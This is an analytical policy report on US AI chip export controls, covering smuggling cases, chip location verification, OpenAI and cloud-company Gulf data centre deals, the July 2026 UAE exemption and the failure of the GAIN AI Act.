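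In his written statement, Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

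Nvidia had a reason to play down smuggling for so long. The more chips are smuggled through Singapore and Malaysia, the stronger the case for restricting sales there, and Nvidia wanted to keep those markets open. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, because evidence of smuggling supported the tighter limits it was asking for. Legal liability also gives chipmakers a reason to be careful about what they admit.

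### What a seller has to know

If a lawful buyer in Malaysia secretly sends a server on to Shenzhen, the chipmaker is liable only if it had "knowledge". Under the export regulations, this includes being aware of a high probability that something is happening, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards the facts. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

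If a company orders 10,000 GPUs for a data centre with enough electricity for 1,000, the seller has to ask about it, because BIS treats an order that doesn't match the buyer's stated needs as a warning sign. A seller that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips is "self-blinding", and can't use its resulting ignorance as a defence.

Under this standard, Huang's assurance that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them is relevant but not decisive, because investigators can also ask what warning signs Nvidia's staff saw and whether they followed them up. The standard also makes it risky for a company to say that a region is full of smugglers, because prosecutors could later quote the remark when asking why the company didn't check a customer there more carefully.

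In the Super Micro case, prosecutors are trying to prove knowledge of smuggling with messages described by Fortune (2026). Another executive sent Liaw a news story about smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. When a broker later sent Liaw a link to an announcement of more smuggling arrests, Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis.

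These exchanges suggest that Liaw knew about the risk. Another message, urging a contact to "run fast before May 13", is weaker evidence. That date was 120 days after the release of the AI diffusion rule, so he may just have wanted to ship before the new restrictions took effect.

BIS can fine foreign resellers without a trial, but imprisoning them requires an arrest and usually an extradition, so prison is little threat to resellers who stay where the US can't have them arrested.

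### Checking where a chip is

Officials would depend less on what sellers know if they could check a chip's location after the sale. In one method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

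A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. It has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

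This method is limited because reply times vary even for chips that haven't been moved, since internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. If those replies take between 5 and 25 milliseconds, the checker has to accept any reply that arrives within 25. A smuggler with a fast private line could then use the extra 20 milliseconds to hide a chip up to 2,000 km further away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near risky borders and registering every chip at a specific site. They also warn that a smuggler who gained control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

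Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the method's chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and its servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. But the method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

Other measures could cover that gap. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors and approved shipping companies that report to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, there would be only about a 1% chance that ten randomly chosen chips were all still there (0.63^10).

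### Kill switches and Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia opposes any requirement to build controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that hackers and hostile governments would exploit a built-in "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. He called it a permanent flaw, because owners could not remove it, and said it would damage trust in American technology. Like Oracle's Ken Glueck, he cited the failure of the Clipper Chip in the 1990s. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip.

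The main reply is that checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to turn it off. The method Avellar and Grunewald describe uses keys that Nvidia already puts in its advanced chips and only measures how long a chip takes to respond. Any added software could contain mistakes, but an attacker who broke this system would mostly be able to learn or falsify a chip's location.

Reber's objection is much stronger against designs that do shut chips down. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio and a lock inside the chip's package. The chip could run only while it held a short-lived permission, which it would renew by passing location checks. In their simulations, the design cut the timing slack to 2.6 milliseconds and caught every attempt to hide a chip 300 km away. But anyone who blocked the radio signal could stop an honest company's data centre.

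Compliant chips would also fail some checks by chance. If the limit rejects one valid reply in 1,000 and each chip is checked hourly, a chip will fail about once every six weeks. An earlier design would have permanently disabled a chip after one failure. Rajaraman and colleagues instead let a chip resume work after its next successful check.

Nvidia's answer to smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, optional software that monitors a data centre's chips and estimates their locations from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The operator stays in control, which avoids Reber's objection but makes the software a weak defence against smuggling, because a company that has secretly moved its chips to China can remove it or never install it. Nvidia could make the software more useful by refusing to supply large buyers in risky countries unless they kept it running. The Chip Security Act, a bill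 before Congress, would go further by making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

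## Which foreign buyers did OpenAI and the cloud companies want to supply?

OpenAI and the large cloud companies wanted to supply almost every country except China and its closest partners. Their position was between Anthropic's and Nvidia's, since they mostly accepted limits on China but wanted American data centres to spread widely elsewhere. After the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, they focused mainly on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the US government exempted eight American companies from licence requirements for AI chips in the UAE, but the biggest project there did not finish its first two buildings until December.

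### OpenAI's own tiers

OpenAI put its position to the White House in March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers but changing who belonged in them:

- **Tier 1:** countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" by using AI in ways that give their citizens more freedom, and that pose little risk of diversion.
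- **Tier 2:** only countries that have failed in the past to keep controlled chips from reaching Tier 3.
- **Tier 3:** China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

This would have moved most of the old Tier 2 into Tier 1. Lehane also wanted to abolish the caps on each country's computing power. Microsoft and Oracle were opposing the same caps at the time.

Lehane called the wider strategy "commercial diplomacy". Under it, the government would help American companies win as much of the market outside China's circle as possible. It would also encourage cross-border investment and organise a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* quotes him asking how America could use its exports and its lead to "win the world".

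The plan would also require data centres in Tier 1 to avoid Chinese equipment, protect model weights and do no work for the armed forces of Tier 3 countries. A buyer in Tier 2 could get advanced chips by meeting the same security standards and adding safeguards against diversion, possibly including some built into the hardware.

OpenAI's tiers sort countries by two different tests, so a government that stops smugglers but represses its people does not clearly belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2. The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is an obvious example, and two months later OpenAI chose it as its first foreign partner. Lehane's list of democratic principles includes preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens, but his wording lets a government qualify by making a commitment, even if it does not change how it rules.

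### What OpenAI has said about China

Lehane wrote that the existing chip controls on China should continue, and that the government could extend them to chips used for reinforcement learning and for running models on a large scale. He did not name Nvidia's H20, but it fits that description. Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20 the same month.

In August 2025, just after the administration had allowed H20 sales again, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded doubtful that reducing the number of chips reaching China would help. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he told a journalist who asked about it, CNBC reported. He thought China might build its own factories or find another workaround.

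OpenAI appears to have kept quiet since then about whether Nvidia should sell particular chips to China, including the H200, and it has not explained why. It needed Nvidia's chips and the administration's approval for its plans in the Gulf, so it had little to gain from taking a side.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres in the United States. The company hoped to start with ten countries.

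The first agreement was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt (GW) data centre in Abu Dhabi. It is part of a larger campus that Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled during Trump's visit that month. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as a 5 GW site, the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, would build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The UAE also promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

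In November 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE is OpenAI's customer and host, and may become a larger investor.

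### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Developers describe these projects in units of electrical power, but export licences count chips. Two Gulf deals give a rough way to convert one into the other. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, expects 84 megawatts (MW) to power about 27,000 GPUs. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates a licence for 35,000 Blackwell chips with a 100 MW data centre. Dividing chips by megawatts gives

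27,000 ÷ 84 ≈ 321 chips per MW

35,000 ÷ 100 = 350 chips per MW

| Project | Power | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 64,000 to 70,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 321,000 to 350,000 |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | 1.6 million to 1.75 million |

Each chip accounts for about 3 kilowatts by this method. The chip itself uses roughly half of that or less, and the rest goes to memory, networking, cooling and other equipment. Later generations of chips will probably use more power each, so the later phases may hold fewer but faster chips.

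By total processing performance (TPP), a Blackwell B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a finished Stargate UAE would equal at least 730,000 H100s. That is about nine times Huawei's data centre at Horinger and 15 times the diffusion rule's basic cap for the whole of the UAE. A single company could hardly have built Stargate UAE under the old rule. An American company with universal approval would have escaped the cap but could have placed only 7% of its computing power in one Tier 2 country. To put 730,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed more than 10 million worldwide, nearly half of what Nvidia is likely to sell in 2026.

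### The cloud companies' plans

Altman, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, all attended an investment forum in Riyadh during Trump's visit. The large American companies announced or expanded plans across both countries in 2025:

| Company | Local partner | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | G42 | 1 GW in Abu Dhabi |
| Microsoft | Khazna, G42's data-centre company | 200 MW of additional capacity in the UAE |
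| Amazon | Humain | Up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh |
| xAI | Humain | 500 MW in Saudi Arabia |
| Google | Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign fund | An AI hub near Dammam, first agreed in 2024 |

Withdrawing the diffusion rule did not give any of them unrestricted access to chips, because the October 2023 rules still required a licence for exports to both countries. Microsoft had a head start. It had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that it had brought chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s.

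The Gulf companies waited longer. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 for each, with security and reporting requirements. It had reportedly waited for the UAE to make progress on its promised investments, and officials also worried about G42's reported ties to Huawei. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

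### The exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a favoured group that includes America's NATO allies. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export control regimes (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

The change for AI chips is narrower than much of the commentary suggested. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a buyer in the UAE still needs a licence unless it appears on an approved list. The list covers three groups:

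- **Emirati government agencies,** including the armed forces but not state-owned companies.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42,** whose approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can apply to join it, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favourably on licences involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The bureau expects the change to reduce applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

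At least in the UAE, the eight companies got the dependable supply without caps that Microsoft had asked for in 2025. Their part in the decision is hard to trace because BIS issued a final rule without first asking for comments and did not explain how it had chosen the companies. BIS did say that the UAE had helped the United States during the war with Iran, and Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) presents the exemption as a reward for that help.

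Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to another possible motive. The royal family member behind G42 and MGX had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The purchase created a serious conflict of interest, whatever its effect. But G42's chips were still arriving slowly long after it, so the war probably explains the timing better.

### What had arrived by the end of 2026

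In December 2026 Khazna finished building the first two data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus, with a combined capacity of 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before customers use it. In October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) had projected that the 200 MW would be operating within the year, so the project may finish slightly late. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) adds that Khazna is about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

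Saudi Arabia is further behind its ambitions. Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and by the end of August 2026 it was serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon's Saudi cloud region was due to open before the end of the year. Humain plans to add 84 MW with Nvidia and has set aside 50 MW of that for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first chips were due in the last quarter of 2026.

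Humain's borrowing indicates its near-term plans better than its press releases do. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that Humain signed in November. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs using about 25 MW, and the other provides up to $373 million for power connections that could serve 1 GW. At 321 chips per MW, the first loan would buy about 8,000 chips for about $36,500 each, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300. Humain has therefore arranged power connections for far more chips than these loans will buy.

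### Gulf money, Gulf energy and Huawei

Supporters of these deals usually argue first that the Gulf has the money and electricity that American AI companies need in huge amounts. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes both as plentiful there. Gulf states can also invest in the United States, and BIS values existing Emirati investment in the country at over $1 trillion.

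The war with Iran has weakened the argument for building in the Gulf. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in August. Just Security found that even before the war, the UAE took an average of 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre, only slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. Its analysis assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and yearly war insurance of 0.5% of the capital cost. Under these fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. Gulf money remains attractive, but investors can as easily spend it on data centres in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

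Supporters also want to keep Huawei out of the Middle East. The American Security Project argues that broad export controls ceded influence over the region's AI industry to China, and that Chinese systems there could help Beijing conduct surveillance. In 2026 Huawei had too few chips even for its Chinese customers, so Gulf governments could not easily have bought from it instead of Nvidia. The argument is stronger for the 2030s, because a ministry that builds its services on American chips and models will find them expensive to replace when Huawei has more to sell.

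The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the policy a gamble that the revenue and innovation will outweigh a greater risk of American technology reaching adversaries, but does not say which approach is right. The policy might also create goodwill, and the UAE has been a useful military partner. But Just Security says Washington seems to have received no new security commitments in return for the July exemption, and expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment.

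### Leakage, repression and building at home

The first worry is that chips in the Gulf will end up in China. Chips would probably be hard to steal from a giant campus, since American operators run much of it and the loss of 60,000 chips would be hard to overlook. The Super Micro case shows that smugglers may fool an inspector with replicas, but replicas can't run paying customers' workloads. Shell companies that each buy a few hundred chips remain the greater risk.

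Chinese companies could more easily rent the chips without moving them. The American government had limited this through conditions in export licences, and Just Security warned in August that the July exemption removed those conditions along with the licences. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably restored much of the protection. Its threshold for Chinese customers is 12 million TPP, which is about 330 B200s, or 0.5% of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. BIS said in July that approved buyers must still obey its controls on particular uses and users, but it has not yet shown how it will apply the new threshold to those buyers.

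Enforcing the limit requires knowing who rents computing power and how much. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors check how much a cloud company rents to each customer, and compare the customer's stated purpose with its actual business. They rate such audits as only moderately effective and fairly intrusive. A Chinese company that rents through an unfamiliar foreign subsidiary might still pass the audit.

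Another objection is that the Gulf governments could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war, as RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns. OpenAI and Microsoft can answer that they will control the computers they operate and can refuse abusive customers. That is reasonable for their own data centres, though a company with billions of dollars invested in Abu Dhabi may hesitate to refuse the government there. The answer does not cover chips that belong to G42 or the Emirati armed forces, which no longer need a licence. The UAE could also press a developer to store its most capable models locally, and since November no American export control on model weights has prevented this.

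Critics such as Anthropic object to American companies building data centres abroad that they could build at home. The UAE's promise to finance equally large American sites is meant to meet this objection, and much of Stargate UAE's computing power will serve an American company anyway. But in a crisis, a foreign government could seize a data centre or cut off its power, and an enemy could bomb it. The promise also does little to ease the chip shortage, since chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to buyers in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon themselves later backed a proposal to serve American buyers first.

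### Exporting complete AI systems

The administration turned these deals into a general policy in July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists three orders that Trump signed alongside the plan, including "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which created the American AI Exports Program. A "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips, servers and cloud services to models, security and finished applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell it to. The government can support the proposals it selects with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees, but the sellers must still obey the export controls.

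OpenAI had asked for much the same thing four months earlier, when Lehane urged the government to promote American AI abroad as well as restrict it. CNAS (2025) describes the spread of the full stack as a cornerstone of the Action Plan. According to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Google had also called for controls that would keep American companies competitive, though it wanted BIS to have more resources to prevent smuggling. Anthropic welcomed much of the finished plan but maintained in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that strict export controls were still crucial.

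The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI inspired the programme. Lehane wrote about building the world's AI on "American rails", but the Biden White House had used the same phrase in January to defend the diffusion rule. Trump had also announced the Gulf deals two months before he signed the order. The companies probably have more influence over how the programme works, because they design the packages and choose the countries. That favours Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which can supply most of a stack themselves, and companies with established partners, such as OpenAI and Oracle. A smaller developer would first have to find a chipmaker and a cloud company willing to join its bid.

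## Who backed the GAIN AI Act, and why did it fail in 2025?

Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. Nvidia opposed it. The bill's lead sponsors, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, proposed it soon after the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December, mainly because the White House opposed it.

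### What a seller would have had to certify

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the most developed version as a separate bill on 6 November 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company applying for a licence to sell AI chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers in a public notice, waited at least 15 business days for requests, and given preference to any American buyer who took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15;
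- it had no overdue American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that used a similar production process or similar supplies;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to refuse any application without this certificate, and could still have refused one that had it.

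The countries of concern were China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and about two dozen others that the United States has put under an arms embargo or designated as sponsors of terrorism. The bill also covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries, wherever the chips were going. Its definition of an AI chip included a memory bandwidth threshold of 1.4 terabytes per second, low enough to cover the H20.

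Banks and Warren had started with a broader text. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the amendment they filed on 2 September and printed in the Congressional Record, would have required a licence to send AI chips to any country outside three favoured groups. Sellers would have had to publish the price and quantity of each planned sale to a country of concern. The amendment also declared that the government should refuse all licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The November bill dropped all three provisions, so some of the criticism of the September text no longer applied.

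### How one order would have gone

Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company. It would first publish a notice and wait three weeks. If an American start-up that wanted cheap chips for running models asked for 2,000 of them and signed a contract within the next three weeks, 8,000 would be left for the Chinese company after a delay of up to six weeks.

Now suppose an American cloud company had ordered 5,000 H200s and Nvidia was two months late delivering them. If BIS decided that the H20 and H200 were comparable and drew on similar supplies, Nvidia could not certify that it had no backlog. BIS would have to refuse the licence for all 8,000 chips, even though no American wanted them. The Chinese company would have to wait until Nvidia caught up, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to deliver the late H200s first.

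The backlog test was therefore much stricter than the 15-day offer. Large cloud companies order so many chips that at least one delivery will often be late, and a single late order could block every sale of comparable chips to China. The bill would have worked almost like a ban when chips were scarce, but when they were plentiful it would have meant some paperwork and a few weeks' delay for Nvidia.

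### The exemption for cloud companies

The November bill also included an exemption that American cloud companies had wanted since the diffusion rule. A "trusted United States person" could send AI chips to any country that was not a country of concern without applying for individual licences, as long as it still owned and controlled the chips once they were running. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10%, and pass a yearly audit or attest that it complied. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) had nearly the same exemption, but Banks and Warren's September amendment did not include one.

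These terms resemble the diffusion rule's universal approval without its limits on foreign countries. A company with chips equal to a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 500,000 in Abu Dhabi, instead of the 70,000 allowed under the diffusion rule. Chips owned by Emirati or Saudi companies would still have needed a licence.

In *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, Fedasiuk (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the exemption the bill's most significant provision and compared it to a "get-out-of-jail-free" card. Fedasiuk argued that the big cloud companies already met most of the exemption's conditions. But those conditions did not limit renting the chips to Chinese customers. The government had been imposing such limits through individual licences, so the exemption could have let companies avoid them unless BIS added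 a similar condition to its regulations.

### Who took which side

By mid-November, Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Anthropic also supported it, while Google and Meta had not taken a position. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these positions, as summarised in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), and called the disagreement a rare split between Nvidia and two of its biggest customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association sided with Nvidia.

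Amazon may have kept its support private to avoid offending Nvidia, a supplier. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported in the autumn that no leading AI developer had issued a formal statement on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said companies feared Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." Some people thought Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. MacKenzie was guessing at other companies' motives, and nobody has shown that Nvidia punished a customer for its politics.

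The exemption probably mattered to Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the bill, at least as much as first refusal on chips did. It would have let them install chips quickly wherever they could find electricity. In late October Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been short of space and power in recent years, not chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the next day that power might be the bottleneck, though chips could become one later. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had welcomed changes to the bill.

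### Whether American buyers were going short

Nvidia mainly argued that the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it said. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Nvidia also wrote on X that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products".

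In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, replied by quoting Nvidia's Jensen Huang as telling investors in August, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." They also pointed out that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, to last until 2028.

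The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. In Transformer's version, it begins "The buzz is", so Huang sounds more like he was repeating market talk. Nvidia later said he meant chips rented through cloud companies, not its own sales. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued that a wait of several months is normal for such complicated products. A full order book does not prove that deliveries are late, and the November bill counted an order as backlog only if the seller could not meet normal delivery times.

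Gregory Allen of CSIS made a better argument for the supporters. He said that demand for Nvidia's chips had far exceeded what TSMC could make since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for buyers elsewhere. This is persuasive for chips that Nvidia has yet to make, because a new H20 uses factory capacity and memory that could go into a product for American buyers. It doesn't apply to the H20s that Nvidia already had in stock when the government restricted them in April 2025, since selling those to China didn't reduce the supply for anyone else.

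Both sides' claims about chip supply are also hard to reconcile with their positions on the bill. According to the letter, if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily meet American demand and keep selling to China. Nvidia said they were plentiful, so the backlog test should have had little effect on its sales. Microsoft supported a law to give American buyers priority, even though it had said it was not short of chips.

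### The case against the bill

Nvidia could still reasonably object to the bill's vagueness. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) points out that officials could easily second-guess a company's forecast after demand had changed, and that a supplier's delay could create a backlog that was not the chipmaker's fault. The November bill left BIS to settle many of these questions in regulations within 90 days, so chipmakers could not have known how strict the rules would be.

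The commentary also warns that foreign buyers would offer less if they knew an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. But a Chinese company with few other sources of good chips would have had little room to bargain. The commentary's warning that public notices would help competitors fits the September text better than the November bill, which specified that sellers would not have to publish customers' names, prices, contract terms or delivery dates.

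Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft, which both supported the bill, are among its donors. The Brookings commentary opposed the bill, so the donations evidently did not determine its conclusion.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, was harsher in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He called the bill protectionism because it would have favoured American buyers even for older chips that he thought posed no threat to national security. He also said it revived key features of the diffusion rule, a loose comparison, since that rule gave nobody a right of first refusal. Howell is more convincing when he calls the bill industrial policy, because a chip that is dangerous in Chinese hands remains dangerous after every American order has been filled. Americans for Responsible Innovation embraced the economic argument, describing the bill as a way to put orders in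 sequence and keep American companies competitive.

Fedasiuk defended the bill as the mildest restriction Congress was likely to accept. He warned that if it failed, its supporters would turn to the SAFE Act. That draft bill would require the government, for at least several months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H20, with no exemption for cloud companies.

### How it dropped out of the defence bill

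The White House opposed the measure well before the Senate voted. In September its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to remove it. According to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025), the administration argued that the requirement would burden foreign buyers and push them towards other suppliers, particularly in China. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) adds that the bill conflicted with the administration's recent deals to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China. But Tom Cotton, the Senate's third-ranking Republican, had endorsed the bill, and Roger Wicker, chair of the Armed Services Committee, kept it in his package of amendments.

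On 9 October the Senate passed the whole defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains that the act was in a package of amendments that senators treated as uncontroversial, so the result is poor evidence of how many would have voted for the act against Trump's wishes.

The House had passed its defence bill in September without the measure. On 30 October, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a separate House version, hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's processors with Xi Jinping, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). By then the most realistic way to pass the measure was to persuade the negotiators to keep the Senate's text.

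On November 19th, Axios reported that the White House legislative affairs office had joined Sacks's effort against the bill, and that officials were calling important lawmakers, including Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none".

Huang came to Washington on 3 December, met Trump and Republican senators, and told reporters outside the House Speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI". But Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported at 12.50 pm Washington time that lawmakers had already kept the measure out, and the final text did not include it. The visit may have helped ensure that nobody put the measure back, but it almost certainly came too late to be the reason lawmakers kept it out.

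### What Nvidia's lobbying added

The GAIN AI Act's omission from the House's defence bill does not alone explain its failure. Another Senate amendment, the FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese technology, was also missing from the House bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Yet the final text restricted such investment, according to MeriTalk. The GAIN AI Act had bipartisan sponsors and support from two of the country's largest companies, but the White House opposed it.

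Nvidia and its trade association had campaigned against the bill in Congress since early September, but the Senate included it anyway. The bill's prospects collapsed only after the White House began calling the Republicans who controlled the negotiations. This suggests that Nvidia, which spent about $5 million on lobbying that year, could not have killed the bill so easily without the administration.

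Nvidia may have had more influence on the administration. Axios credited Huang with convincing important officials that the United States benefits when an American company serves the Chinese market. His influence had limits, though, because Trump had declined only weeks earlier to discuss Blackwell sales with Xi. Sacks already opposed broad export controls, and the bill would have limited the president's freedom to trade chip sales for concessions from Beijing, so the White House would probably have opposed it even if Nvidia had stayed silent. Nvidia strengthened that opposition by insisting that no American customer was short of chips, which countered the bill's most popular argument.

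Some officials had also questioned whether a law was needed, since the Commerce Department could already impose such controls, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. BIS showed that the department had this power when it put a similar condition in its January 2026 policy on H200 sales. But BIS can withdraw that condition at any time, and the cloud companies did not get their exemption.

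## How did companies line up on the chip bills of 2026?

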